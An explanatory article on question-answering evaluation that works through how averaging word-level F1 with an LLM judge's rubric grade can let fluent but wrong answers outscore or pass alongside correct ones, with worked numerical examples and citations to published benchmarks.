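# Averaging an LLM judge's rating with word-level F1: does the composite score reward fluent but wrong answers?

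## What do word-level F1 and a rubric-based judge each measure?

In question answering, a program usually grades a language model's answer against a reference answer, or gold answer, which people have agreed to treat as correct. Word-level F1, also called token F1, measures how much the words in the two answers overlap. An LLM judge is a second language model prompted to grade the answer against a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale. Some evaluations average the two scores into a composite. Whether that composite rewards fluent but wrong answers depends on what each score measures and misses.

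Take the question "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize, and in what field?" The reference answer is "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, in chemistry." Suppose three systems reply:

- **Short and right:** "Chemistry, in 1911."
- **Long and right:** "It was in 1911 that the Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Curie the prize for a second time. The award was in chemistry, and it recognised her discovery of radium and polonium."
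- **Fluent and wrong:** "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1903, in chemistry, for discovering radium and polonium."

The wrong answer gives the year of her first prize but is otherwise true, and its wording is closer to the reference than that of either right answer. A person who knows the date spots the mistake at once, but a program needs a rule to detect it. Requiring the reference's exact wording rejects both right answers, while accepting anything close to that wording accepts the wrong one.

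### Counting shared words

Word-level F1 is usually calculated as in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), a reading-comprehension benchmark. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia passages, with every answer copied from the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". They chose this format partly because such answers are easier to grade than free-form ones. A system that finds the right place in the passage will use almost the same words as the reference. At worst, it copies a word too many or too few, and F1 gives partial credit for that. People answering from the same passage reached only 86.8% F1 against one another, so a score below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

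Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, hosts the official scoring script. The script first normalises both texts, in this order:

1. It puts everything in lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation.
3. It deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. It removes extra spaces, and then splits the text into words at the spaces that remain.

Normalisation stops a capital letter or a full stop from lowering the score, but it can also remove meaningful differences. The script deletes the decimal point, so "3.5" and "35" become identical, and it reduces "Hepatitis A" to "hepatitis". It does not match synonyms or word forms, so "win" and "won" count as different words.

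Exact match, the simplest score on the normalised text, is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. All three Curie answers get 0.

F1 takes more steps to calculate. After normalisation, the wrong answer has 16 words and the reference has 11. The script counts shared words with repeats, so "in" counts twice because it appears twice in both texts. The other shared words are "Marie", "Curie", "won", "her", "second", "Nobel", "prize" and "chemistry", which brings the total to 10.

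- Precision is the share of the generated answer's words that also occur in the reference: 10/16 = 0.625.
- Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the generated answer: 10/11 = 0.909.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.625 × 0.909 / (0.625 + 0.909) = 0.74.

Doubling the number of shared words and dividing by the combined length of the two texts gives the same result, 20/27. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For example, the one-word reply "Chemistry" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/11. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.17.

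Some evaluations report recall alone. Others compare sets of words, ignoring repeats, and divide the number of distinct words in common by the number of distinct words in either text. The results differ a good deal:

| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap of word sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Long and right | 0 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
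| Fluent and wrong | 0 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

An evaluation that calls its metric only "word overlap" could thus report 0.56, 0.74 or 0.91 for the same wrong sentence, depending on the measure. Recall scores the long right answer far above the short one because it doesn't penalize extra words, whereas F1 scores them about equally. Recall, F1 and the overlap of word sets all rank the wrong answer first. Only under precision does a right answer rank first. It is the short one, because all of its words occur in the reference.

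When a question has several reference answers, the script scores the generated answer against each and keeps the highest score. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two additional answers for every question in their development and test sets, partly for this purpose. A second reference, "Chemistry, in 1911", would raise the short answer's score from 0.43 to 1. The wrong answer would keep its score of 0.74 from the longer reference.

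*MemRR* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the long-term memory of AI assistants, uses the same formula but sets F1 to 1 when both texts are empty, whereas the SQuAD script returns 0.

### What goes into a judge's prompt

Developers add an LLM judge because word-overlap metrics penalise correct answers that are phrased differently from the reference. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching documents in several rounds. It makes this criticism of exact match and F1, and adds that they also penalise correct answers for including relevant context absent from the reference.

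A judge's prompt is a template with slots for the material to grade. In *Hippocampus*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) print the complete prompt they used with GPT-5 as the judge to test a memory module for AI agents. It tells the model to act as an impartial evaluator and supplies the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. It then gives the criteria, describes each level from 1 to 5, and tells the model to output only the integer. This is reference-based judging because the prompt contains the reference answer. In reference-free judging, the model sees no reference and must rely on what it already knows.

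Rubrics for question answering use a few common criteria. Correctness is whether the answer's statements are true or agree with the reference. Completeness is whether the answer addresses every part of the question. Relevance is whether it keeps to the question, and clarity is how easy it is to follow. The wrong Curie answer fails on correctness but does well on the rest. It counts as complete because it appears to address both the year and the field, whether or not what it says about them is true.

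The *Hippocampus* rubric combines correctness, completeness and clarity into one rating. A 5 is for a perfect answer, a 4 allows minor issues or slight omissions, a 3 covers noticeable errors or missing major points, and a 1 is for a totally wrong answer. It isn't clear what rating the wrong Curie answer should get. The year is half of what the question asked for, which suggests a 3 or lower, but a lenient grader could call one wrong word in an otherwise true sentence a minor issue. A 3 is also hard to interpret, because an answer can get one for containing an error or for leaving something out.

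Lei and colleagues leave less to the judge's discretion. Their scale runs from 0 to 1 in quarter steps, and the rubric reserves 0 for answers that miss or contradict the reference. An answer that has some real overlap with the reference but is substantially wrong gets 0.25. A correct answer loses a quarter of a point for needless filler. The judge must also accept any wording and grade against the reference, not by how plausible the answer sounds. Under this rubric the short Curie answer should get 1, the long one perhaps 0.75, and the wrong one 0 or 0.25. The judge returns a brief explanation with its score, and Lei and colleagues average the scores of two judges from different model families to reduce the effect of either model's quirks.

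### One rating or several, graded or yes/no

A judge can also rate each criterion separately. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for building such judges, argues that separate scores show where judges agree and disagree, while a single overall score does not show which requirement an answer failed. Averaging the criteria with equal weight removes this benefit. A wrong answer that scores 1 for correctness and 5 each for completeness, relevance and clarity averages 4 out of 5. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade legal answers, prefers using ordinary code to turn points into a grade, because language models make mistakes when adding.

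A judge can also give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a graded rating. Aghajani Asl and colleagues give their judge the question, a list of acceptable answers and the system's answer, and ask whether the system's answer implies any item on the list. The prompt has no criterion for clarity or completeness, so it doesn't tell the judge to reward style. However, an answer can meet this test and still include a false claim.

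Binary verdicts can still carry detail if the rubric breaks the question into parts. For Curie the parts might be "gives the year as 1911" and "gives the field as chemistry", and the wrong answer would pass only the second. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes HealthBench, which tests medical dialogue this way, using 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians. It also describes SedarEval, where some items add points for correct content and others deduct points for errors. Keeping added and deducted points separate distinguishes a right answer that lost points from a wrong answer that gained some, since both may get the same score on a single scale.

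There is some evidence that graders agree more on binary verdicts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write long research reports, compared judges with human annotators and found agreement of about 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and about 0.53 to 0.57 with three. These are also F1 scores, but they are computed over verdicts, not shared words. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without adding discriminating power. Part of the drop must be mechanical, since three labels offer more ways to disagree than two, and *SoK* notes that coarser labels discard information. *Autorubric* sensibly recommends matching the format to the criterion. Yes or no suits criteria with a defensible threshold, such as whether a date is correct, and levels suit qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity.

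A judge's rating depends partly on the grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had people and language models grade the same tasks on different scales. Across all tasks combined, the two groups agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. Converting a judge's "4 out of 5" to 0.8 does not remove this dependence on the scale, so the 0.8 is not a measured quantity in the way that 10 shared words out of 11 is.

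### Checking a judge against people

Correlation measures how closely a judge's ratings rise and fall with human ratings of the same answers. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders' verdicts. It is the share of answers on which they agree minus the share on which they would agree by chance, divided by the largest possible difference, which is 1 minus the chance share.

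Neither number is the same as accuracy. *SoK* points out that the correlation can be 1 even when every grade is three points too high. That error doesn't affect how systems rank, but it can determine whether a single answer passes.

Many papers report only the raw rate of agreement. Aghajani Asl and colleagues had a human expert grade 300 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed on 90%. How good that is depends partly on the share of answers each of them passed. If both passed 80%, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The direction of the 30 disagreements also matters. If 100 of the 300 answers were wrong and all 30 disagreements were among them, the judge would have passed 30% of the wrong answers (its false acceptance rate) while still agreeing with the expert on 90%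 of all answers.

Lei and colleagues report still higher agreement, even on a five-level scale, with each judge scoring between 92% and 100% on each of seven question types. They sampled about 50 answers per type, so each disagreement changes a figure by about two points. Their judges also had an easier task than those in *ResearchRubrics*, because they had a short reference answer to compare against instead of a long report to assess.

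### Where each measure is blind

F1 gives every word the same weight. Replacing "1911" with "1903" in the reference sentence makes it false, while replacing "won" with "received" leaves its meaning essentially unchanged, but both versions score 10/11, or 0.91. Word order doesn't affect F1, so "France beat Brazil" scores 1 against "Brazil beat France".

Lei and colleagues recommend word-level F1 for concrete answers such as dates, amounts and names, which is reasonable when the answer contains little else. If the reference answer is just "1911", the reply "1903" scores 0. If both are full sentences, most of the score comes from the other words they share.

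A judge can in principle tell these cases apart, because it can consider the meaning of the whole sentence. But its rating is an opinion, and nobody can recompute it by hand as they can an F1 score. This matters in the FAIR-RAG experiments, where one of the systems compared was ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and searching. On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, ReAct's average F1 was 0.028. The judge, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, passed 50.3% of ReAct's answers, although only 9.6% contained the text of the reference answer. Perhaps ReAct often gave the right answer in different words, or perhaps the judge was too generous. Running the judge again would not settle it, since, as *Autorubric* notes, consistency cannot establish that a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Somebody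 has to read a sample of the answers and check them against the facts.

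## How are the two combined into one score?

The simplest way to combine a judge's rating with word overlap is to put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the mean. Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, give the clearest published example. They were trying to make a small language model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, answer factual questions more accurately by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They scored each answer with this formula:

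composite score = 0.5 × token overlap + 0.5 × (judge's grade / 5)

The grade comes from another language model, Mistral Small 3.1. Its prompt contains the question, the generated answer and the reference answer, and tells it to evaluate correctness, relevance and completeness on five levels:

| Grade | What the rubric asks for | Grade / 5 | (Grade − 1) / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully correct, complete and relevant | 1.0 | 1.00 |
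| 4 | Mostly correct, with minor inaccuracies or missing details | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Partially correct, with significant omissions or minor errors | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Mostly incorrect or irrelevant, with small fragments that match | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Totally wrong, irrelevant or made up | 0.2 | 0.00 |

Some of the rating levels are hard to tell apart. A 4 allows "minor inaccuracies" and a 3 allows "minor errors", so an answer with one wrong date could get either. A 2 gives credit for matching fragments, so the composite score counts some overlap twice, once in the judge's rating and again in F1. The judge must also state whether the answer contains fabricated information not found in the reference, but the formula doesn't use this. That judgment would be unreliable when the reference is as short as "Harvard University", because almost any explanation adds something the reference lacks.

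Chang and Yasin combine the two measures because they see them as complementary. They describe word overlap as an easily computed but precise proxy for correctness when reference answers are short, and they use the judge to assess meaning. They also wanted a graded score that would rise when an answer improved, even if it was still not fully correct.

Their case for overlap is strongest when the generated answers are short too, but the model could write up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They describe token overlap as agreement on n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive tokens) but give no formula, and the choice of formula can change the score a lot. Suppose the reference is "Harvard University" and a correct answer of 38 words contains each of those words once. Recall is 1, but F1 is only 0.10. If the judge gives the answer a 5, the composite is 1.00 with recall and 0.55 with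 F1.

Chang and Yasin also used token overlap to tune their method. For each question, they tried five settings and kept the one that scored highest on a different formula, 0.7 × token overlap − 0.3 × normalised perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and they used it as a stand-in for poor fluency. Because the tuning directly raised the overlap half of the composite, that half is not an independent check on the tuned answers.

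### What a totally wrong answer gets

If a five-point grade is divided by 5 to turn it into a fraction, a totally wrong answer still gets 0.2, because the lowest grade is 1. A system that answered every question wrongly would therefore score 20%. *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), which tests robots on questions about their surroundings, instead uses (grade − 1)/4, which gives a wrong answer 0. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), in the same field, divides by 5, as does *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of language tests for 20 Indonesian languages.

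A scale that starts at 0 avoids the problem. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric from the software library RAGAS in which the judge gives a rating of 0, 2 or 4 and the library divides that rating by 4. It runs two prompts that present the answers in different orders and averages the results to reduce any effect of position.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, calls the subtraction method min-max normalisation. It warns that this method can widen an indicator's range and so increase its effect on the total. The effect is easy to work out here, because grade/5 equals 0.2 + 0.8 × (grade − 1)/4. Substituting this into Chang and Yasin's formula gives:

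composite score = 0.1 + 0.5 × token overlap + 0.4 × (grade − 1)/4

Every answer gets the 0.1, so it can't change which of two answers ranks higher, though it helps both reach a cut-off. Although the stated weights are equal, moving from the judge's worst grade to its best adds only 0.4 to the composite, while moving from no word overlap to full overlap adds 0.5. The judge's smaller range can change which answer ranks higher.

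### What equal weights do

With equal weights, one rubric point counts as much as 0.2 of F1 if the grade is divided by 5, or 0.25 if it is rescaled as (grade − 1)/4. In the Curie example, the fluent wrong answer's F1 was 0.31 higher than the short right answer's, enough to offset about one and a half rubric points under Chang and Yasin's formula.

Each part's influence on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary, as well as on its weight. If a judge gives every answer a 4, its rating adds 0.4 to every composite and overlap alone decides the order. The effect is milder when both parts vary but one varies more. Suppose the overlap scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the converted ratings 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so overlap has nine times the variance of the ratings and accounts for 90% of the variance in their average.

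*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indicators, proposes measuring a component's importance by how much the composite's variance would be expected to fall if that component were fixed. It argues that the weights in a linear average instead measure how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. In most of the cases it examined, no set of weights would have given the components their intended importance.

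Overlap seems to have had more influence than the judge on how answers ranked under Chang and Yasin's most successful method, because overlap scores varied more. They report a variance of 0.42 for overlap, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the figure is presumably a standard deviation. The judge's grades, divided by 5, run from 0.2 to 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed about 0.4.

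### Turning the average into "accuracy"

Chang and Yasin count an answer as accurate if its composite is at least 0.6, and report the share of such answers as accuracy. The overlap that an answer needs then depends on its grade:

| Grade | Overlap needed with grade / 5 | Overlap needed with (grade − 1) / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
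| 1 | 1.00 | Cannot pass |

A fully correct answer fails if its overlap is below 0.2. If overlap means F1 and the reference has two words, every answer longer than 18 words fails. An answer the judge rates mostly incorrect passes with an overlap of 0.8.

One of Chang and Yasin's examples comes close to combining full overlap with a grade of 1. The question was in which episode a contestant entered a reality show, and the reference answer was "7". The adjusted model wrote "77777", and the judge gave it a 1. A program that splits numbers into digits and compares the sets of distinct digits would find an overlap of 1, for a composite of exactly 0.6. The SQuAD script would treat "77777" as a single word that doesn't match, for a composite of 0.1. Whether this answer counts as accurate could therefore depend on how the program splits up text.

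The OECD handbook notes that critics often object that cut-offs are arbitrary and discard information. In its example, a country 25% above the average and one 300% above it both count as "above average". A cut-off is easier to interpret when it applies to one kind of measurement. *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, averages three judge scores for correctness and labels an answer correct if the mean reaches a set threshold. It reports that label alongside its word-overlap scores, which don't affect it. Chang and Yasin also graded their answers strictly, as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and far fewer passed.

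### Why strength in one part hides failure in the other

Taking the arithmetic mean of F1 and the judge's rating lets a gain in one offset an equal loss in the other, however low the other already is. An answer with an F1 of 1 and a converted rating of 0 gets 0.5, the same as an answer with 0.5 on both. F1 avoids this problem by using the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is why the one-word reply "Chemistry" got a low F1 despite its perfect precision.

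DriveLM, a benchmark of questions about driving scenes, shows the effect in published results. *Integrating Object Detection Modality into Visual Language Model* (2024) gives its formula:

- 0.4 for a rating out of 100 from ChatGPT, which compares the answer with the reference.
- 0.2 for exact-match accuracy.
- 0.2 for how well the answer locates objects in the image.
- 0.2 for the average of three text-similarity scores based on shared words and phrases.

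One system in that paper, DriveLM-Agent, had an accuracy of 0 but still got a final score of 0.33. The judge's rating of 67.75 contributed 0.27 of that. Exact match can be 0 because of formatting, so this doesn't prove the answers were wrong. But a reader who sees only the final score has no reason to investigate.

The judge's larger weight can also decide a ranking. *Driving with InternVL* (2024), the winning entry in a competition on this benchmark, compares two versions of its model. Version 1 did better on exact match (0.772 against 0.734), on locating objects and on every text-similarity score. Version 2 had the higher judge rating, 65.3 against 60.0, and won overall with 0.600 against 0.586. The judge may have recognised correct answers in unfamiliar wording, or it may have preferred how version 2 wrote, and the final score doesn't show which. *Prune2Drive* (2025) still used the same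 weights, with a prompt that asked ChatGPT for ratings as exact as 62 or 78 but gave no criteria beyond closeness to the correct answer.

Singh, Sarkar and Cohan (2024), in *SCIDQA*, average six scores with equal weights in their "Avg" column. They tested language models on 2,937 questions from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, using the paper authors' replies as reference answers. Three of the scores measure similarity to the reference: ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, while BLEURT and BERTScore compare the texts with neural networks. The other three are ratings from different judges, each an average of relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness. Accuracy is a quarter of each rating, and the ratings are half of the column, so accuracy has one eighth of the stated weight.

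When the models had the full text of the papers, the average judge ratings were 68.1 for GPT-4, 68.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 66.8 for GPT-4o. In the "Avg" column, GPT-4 scores 49.3 and the other two score 54.0. Since the judge ratings are almost the same, GPT-4's deficit comes entirely from the similarity scores.

An average can also hide a mistake. For at least eight models that answered without seeing the papers, the BLEURT and BERTScore columns show values such as 0.4 and 0.5, where other models have about 40 and 50. Singh and colleagues probably left these scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that access to the full text raised Vicuna 7B's average by 25 points, the largest gain of any model. Multiplying its two small scores by 100 would reduce that gain to about 14 points. Readers can see the mistake only because the paper also prints the separate columns.

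Software for evaluating AI systems now offers such averages as a built-in option. Arize documents an evaluator that takes a weighted average of a judge's verdict on correctness and a check that the answer ends with a citation tag. With those settings, a wrong answer still earns some credit if it has the tag. The evaluator stores every sub-score and the judge's reasoning, so users can check how it calculated the total.

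### Reporting the two side by side

Studies of conversational memory, which test whether an AI system can answer questions about earlier conversations, more often report the judge and F1 in separate columns. Lei and colleagues describe both as widely used in this field and treat the judge as the primary measure. *HiMem* (2026) also treats the judge as primary, because memory systems compress and rephrase conversations to different degrees. *Mem++* (2026) does too, because F1 is known to handle rephrased answers poorly.

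Patel and Patel (2025), in *ENGRAM*, show how much the separate columns can matter. They compared their memory system with five others on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The last column below is the equal-weight average of their two results, which they did not calculate:

| System | Judge | F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENGRAM | 77.6 | 21.1 | 49.3 |
| MemOS | 73.0 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
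| Mem0 | 64.7 | 42.9 | 53.8 |
| LangMem | 55.3 | 39.2 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI | 52.8 | 32.1 | 42.4 |
| Zep | 42.3 | 27.1 | 34.7 |

ENGRAM ranks first on the judge's rating and last on F1, and would rank third on the average of the two. Patel and Patel attribute its low F1 to longer responses. They treat the judge's rating as the principal measure because changing a fact in an answer barely affects F1. That is a good reason, though the choice also favours their own system. Reporting the two scores in separate columns lets readers weigh them for themselves and calculate the average if they want it. They couldn't work out the separate scores if only the average were reported.

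*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) found a similar disagreement between F1 and judge scores among six systems on LoCoMo. SimpleMem had a higher F1 than A-MEM (0.268 against 0.116), but its judge score was below 0.30, and the paper considers A-MEM stronger in meaning. The paper uses the judge as a proxy for human opinion, so the comparison shows that the two measures disagree, but not which one is right.

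Some evaluations, such as *Memory Tax* (2026), deliberately leave out overlap. *Memory Tax* checks its judge against human labels and finds agreement of 95.1% and 97.3% on two benchmarks with free-form answers. Others combine criteria so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. In *EmbGen*, Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues (2026) report overlap separately and count an answer as correct only if the judge rates its factual accuracy as strong and its completeness as at least adequate.

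Word overlap can shape the system being tested even when the results list it separately from the judge's score. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) report F1, BLEU-1 (another word-overlap score) and a judge's score in separate columns. But they train their memory system by trial and error with F1 as the only reward for a good answer, so the training favours answers worded like the reference.

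## When does a wrong answer outscore a right one?

A wrong answer can outscore a right one if it copies most of a long reference and the judge gives it a little credit. Under Chang and Yasin's formula, this happens whenever

wrong answer's F1 − right answer's F1 > 0.2 × (right answer's grade − wrong answer's grade)

For example, if the judge gives the right answer a 5 and the wrong one a 2, the wrong answer outscores the right one when its F1 is more than 0.6 higher. The treaty and university answers below and their grades are hypothetical, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

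### One wrong year in a long reference

Suppose the question is "In what year was the treaty signed?" and the reference answer is "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1783". One system replies "1783". Another replies "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1873", with two digits swapped.

The reference has seven words once normalisation removes "the". The wrong sentence also has seven and shares six of them, so its F1 is 12/14, or 0.857. The right answer shares its only word, so its F1 is 2/8, or 0.25. If the judge gives the wrong sentence a 2 and the right answer a 5, the composites are:

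- **Wrong sentence:** 0.5 × 0.857 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.629
- **Right answer:** 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625

The wrong sentence wins by 0.004. Changing its grade or the scaling can reverse the result:

| Answer | Grade | Composite with grade / 5 | Composite with (grade − 1) / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1783" | 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Sentence with 1873 | 1 | 0.529 | 0.429 |
| Sentence with 1873 | 2 | 0.629 | 0.554 |
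| Sentence with 1873 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.679 |

With grades rescaled as (grade − 1)/4, a three-grade gap offsets an F1 difference of 0.75 instead of 0.6, so the wrong sentence's F1 lead of 0.607 is no longer enough for it to outscore the right answer. If the judge gives the wrong sentence a 3, it scores higher under both scalings.

The result also depends on how short the right answer is. "In 1783" would score 0.722, because "in" also appears in the reference. "It was signed in 1783" would score 0.833, and the wrong sentence couldn't beat that even if the judge rated it 4. So the system most at risk is one that gives only the year, even though the question asked for nothing more.

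Dividing the grade by 5 can put a wrong answer ahead even when the judge makes no mistake, because a grade of 1 becomes 0.2 instead of 0. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* lists cases where F1 and meaning disagree. In one, the question is whether some software is compatible with Mac. The reference is "compatible with Mac", and the model answers "not compatible with Mac", which has an F1 of 0.857. Suppose another system answered "Yes", which is right but has an F1 of 0 because it shares no words with the reference. If the judge gives the wrong answer a 1 and the right one a 5, the composite is 0.529 for the wrong answer and 0.500 for the right one.

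With the judge's grade rescaled as (grade − 1)/4, a wrong answer graded 1 has a composite score of at most 0.5, and a right answer graded 5 has at least 0.5. A wrong answer can therefore outscore a right one only if the judge gives it some credit or marks the right answer down.

### How long the reference has to be

A wrong answer doesn't have to beat a right one to distort the results, because it also counts as accurate if it reaches Chang and Yasin's cut-off of 0.6. An answer that copies a reference of *n* words but changes one of them has an F1 of (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each grade implies a minimum length:

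| Grade | Overlap needed to reach 0.6 | Shortest reference for which one changed word still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | None |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 words |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 words |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 words |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 words |

These lengths are word counts after normalisation. Most full sentences have at least five words, so a grade of 2 is usually enough for a wrong answer that copies the rest of the reference. If the grade is rescaled as (grade − 1)/4, a grade of 2 requires an overlap of 0.95, so the reference must have at least 20 words.

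Real wrong answers usually differ from the reference in more than the incorrect fact, and any other difference in wording lowers F1 too. Patel and Patel illustrate the weakness of F1 with "Fiona was born in March" and "Fiona is born in February". The two sentences share three of their five words, for an F1 of 0.6. The harmless change from "was" to "is" lowers F1 as much as the wrong month does. An answer like this would need a rating of 3 from the judge to pass.

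In longer texts, a wrong answer can differ from the reference in many places and still have a high F1. LlamaIndex's *Correctness Evaluator*, a guide to a judge in a library for building language-model applications, includes an example in which GPT-4 grades a wrong explanation of Einstein's theory of relativity. The answer copies most of the reference but attributes the warping of space and time to magnetic fields. GPT-4 gave it 2.5 out of 5 and wrote that it contained significant mistakes.

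After normalisation, the reference has 199 words, the answer has 166, and they share 147. F1 is therefore 294/365, or 0.81, and the composite is 0.65. That is above Chang and Yasin's cut-off, although the judge identified the error. The judge alone would have failed the answer, since the default pass mark in *Correctness*, LlamaIndex's documentation for the same judge, is 4. A fully correct explanation in different words would score lower than the magnetic answer if its F1 were below about 0.3. Rescaling the grade as (grade − 1)/4 instead gives the magnetic answer a composite of 0.59, just below the cut-off.

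### Why a short reference changes the result

With a short reference, a wrong answer has few words to copy. Take Chang and Yasin's question about which university gave the artist El Anatsui an honorary doctorate in 2016, for which the reference is "Harvard University". The table compares two wrong answers with a right one at every grade:

| Answer | F1 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
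|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "Stanford University" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Wrong: "El Anatsui received an honorary doctorate from Stanford University in 2016" | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Right: the same sentence with "Harvard University" | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The judge's grade affects the composite far more than F1 does here. Raising the grade from 1 to 5 adds 0.4 to any composite, while the largest difference in F1 between these answers adds only 0.17. If the right sentence gets a 5, "Stanford University" can outscore it only if the judge makes a gross error and gives that answer a 5 too, and the long wrong sentence can't outscore it at any grade.

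F1 still gives "Stanford University" 0.5 for the word "University" and penalises the right answer for its length. A right answer of 38 words gets a composite score of only 0.55 even when the judge rates it 5, so "Stanford University" would tie with it at a rating of 3 and beat it at a rating of 4.

When the reference is a single word, a wrong answer can't outscore a right one that the judge grades 5. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), which compares memory systems for AI agents, uses the reference "Sweden" to show how F1 penalises full sentences. It reports an F1 of 1 for "Sweden" and 0.40 for "The country is Sweden", so with a grade of 5 their composites would be 1 and 0.70. "Norway" shares no words with the reference, so its composite can't exceed 0.5, whatever grade the judge gives it.

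Answer length can still distort comparisons between systems. In the same paper, one model's average F1 on the LoCoMo questions ranged from 18.7% to 52.9% when only the answering prompt changed, with the highest score coming from a prompt for terse answers. That difference adds 0.17 to an equal-weight composite, as much as 1.7 grades from the judge. A terse system could therefore rank above a wordier one that the judge rated more than a full grade higher.

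Many question-answering benchmarks have short references. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives average lengths of 2.16 words for Natural Questions, 2.46 for HotpotQA and 10.98 for TopiOCQA, a conversational benchmark. Human graders checked 1,200 answers to questions from these benchmarks and judged 239 wrong. The wrong answers had an average F1 of 0.10, and 3.8% had an F1 of 0.5 or more. An answer with an F1 of 0.10 can't reach a composite of 0.6 even if the judge gives it full marks. The treaty result therefore depends on a level of word overlap that was rare among those wrong answers, though it may be more common on benchmarks whose references are all full sentences.

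### What a lenient judge adds

Under some rubrics, the judge also gives wrong answers partial credit. *STARK* (Jain, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system for AI agents with a judge that grades answers from 1 to 5. Its rubric gives a 3 to partial matches, such as "wrong date but correct event". The treaty sentence fits that description, and a 3 would put it ahead of "1783" under both scalings. The rubric also gives a 1 to answers that contradict the reference, which the sentence does, but a judge would probably follow the more specific example. Jain and colleagues count only a 4 or 5 as correct, so the sentence would fail with a 3. It would pass if someone averaged the same grade with F1 and used a cut-off of 0.6.

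Yes-or-no judges can be even more generous. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* reprints a prompt, adapted from a system called Nemori, that tells the judge to be generous and to accept any answer with the same meaning or topic as the reference. The treaty sentence is on the same topic. If the judge passed it and the composite counted a pass as 1, the sentence would score 0.929.

The prompt in *AMA* (2026), another memory system, also accepts answers that touch on the same core topic or object. It requires dates to refer to the same time period, so its judge should reject 1873, but it has no equivalent rule for names. If a judge took the topic rule literally and passed "Stanford University", that answer's composite would be 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the correct sentence.

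The generous wording in both prompts is meant to stop the judge from rejecting right answers for being long or differently worded, a fault that F1 has. But "same topic" is a much weaker requirement than "same meaning", and a wrong answer is nearly always on topic.

A rubric can also require the opposite. *DUET* (2026), which pairs an agent that answers questions with one that grades the answers, instructs the grader to give a fluent, well-formatted answer a low score if its central figure is wrong. If that low score converted to a rating of 0, the treaty sentence would score 0.429, clearly below "1783".

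### Overlap that ignores length

Recall, unlike F1, doesn't penalise padding. If the system with the wrong treaty date adds 20 more words about the negotiations, none of them in the reference, its F1 falls from 0.857 to 0.353. With a grade of 2, its composite falls from 0.629 to 0.376. If the composite uses recall instead of F1, it stays at 0.629. The right answer "1783" has a recall of 1/7, so its composite is 0.571, which is below the padded wrong answer's score.

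Recall also rewards guessing. Suppose a system answers the El Anatsui question with "Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Yale and Stanford University". The list contains both words of the reference, so recall is 1, and the composite is 0.6 even if the judge gives the lowest grade. With F1 instead of recall, the composite would be 0.32. Chang and Yasin would count such a list as wrong under their strict grading. Their prompt gives "Newton, Einstein, and Galileo discovered gravity" as an example of an incorrect answer when the reference is Isaac Newton.

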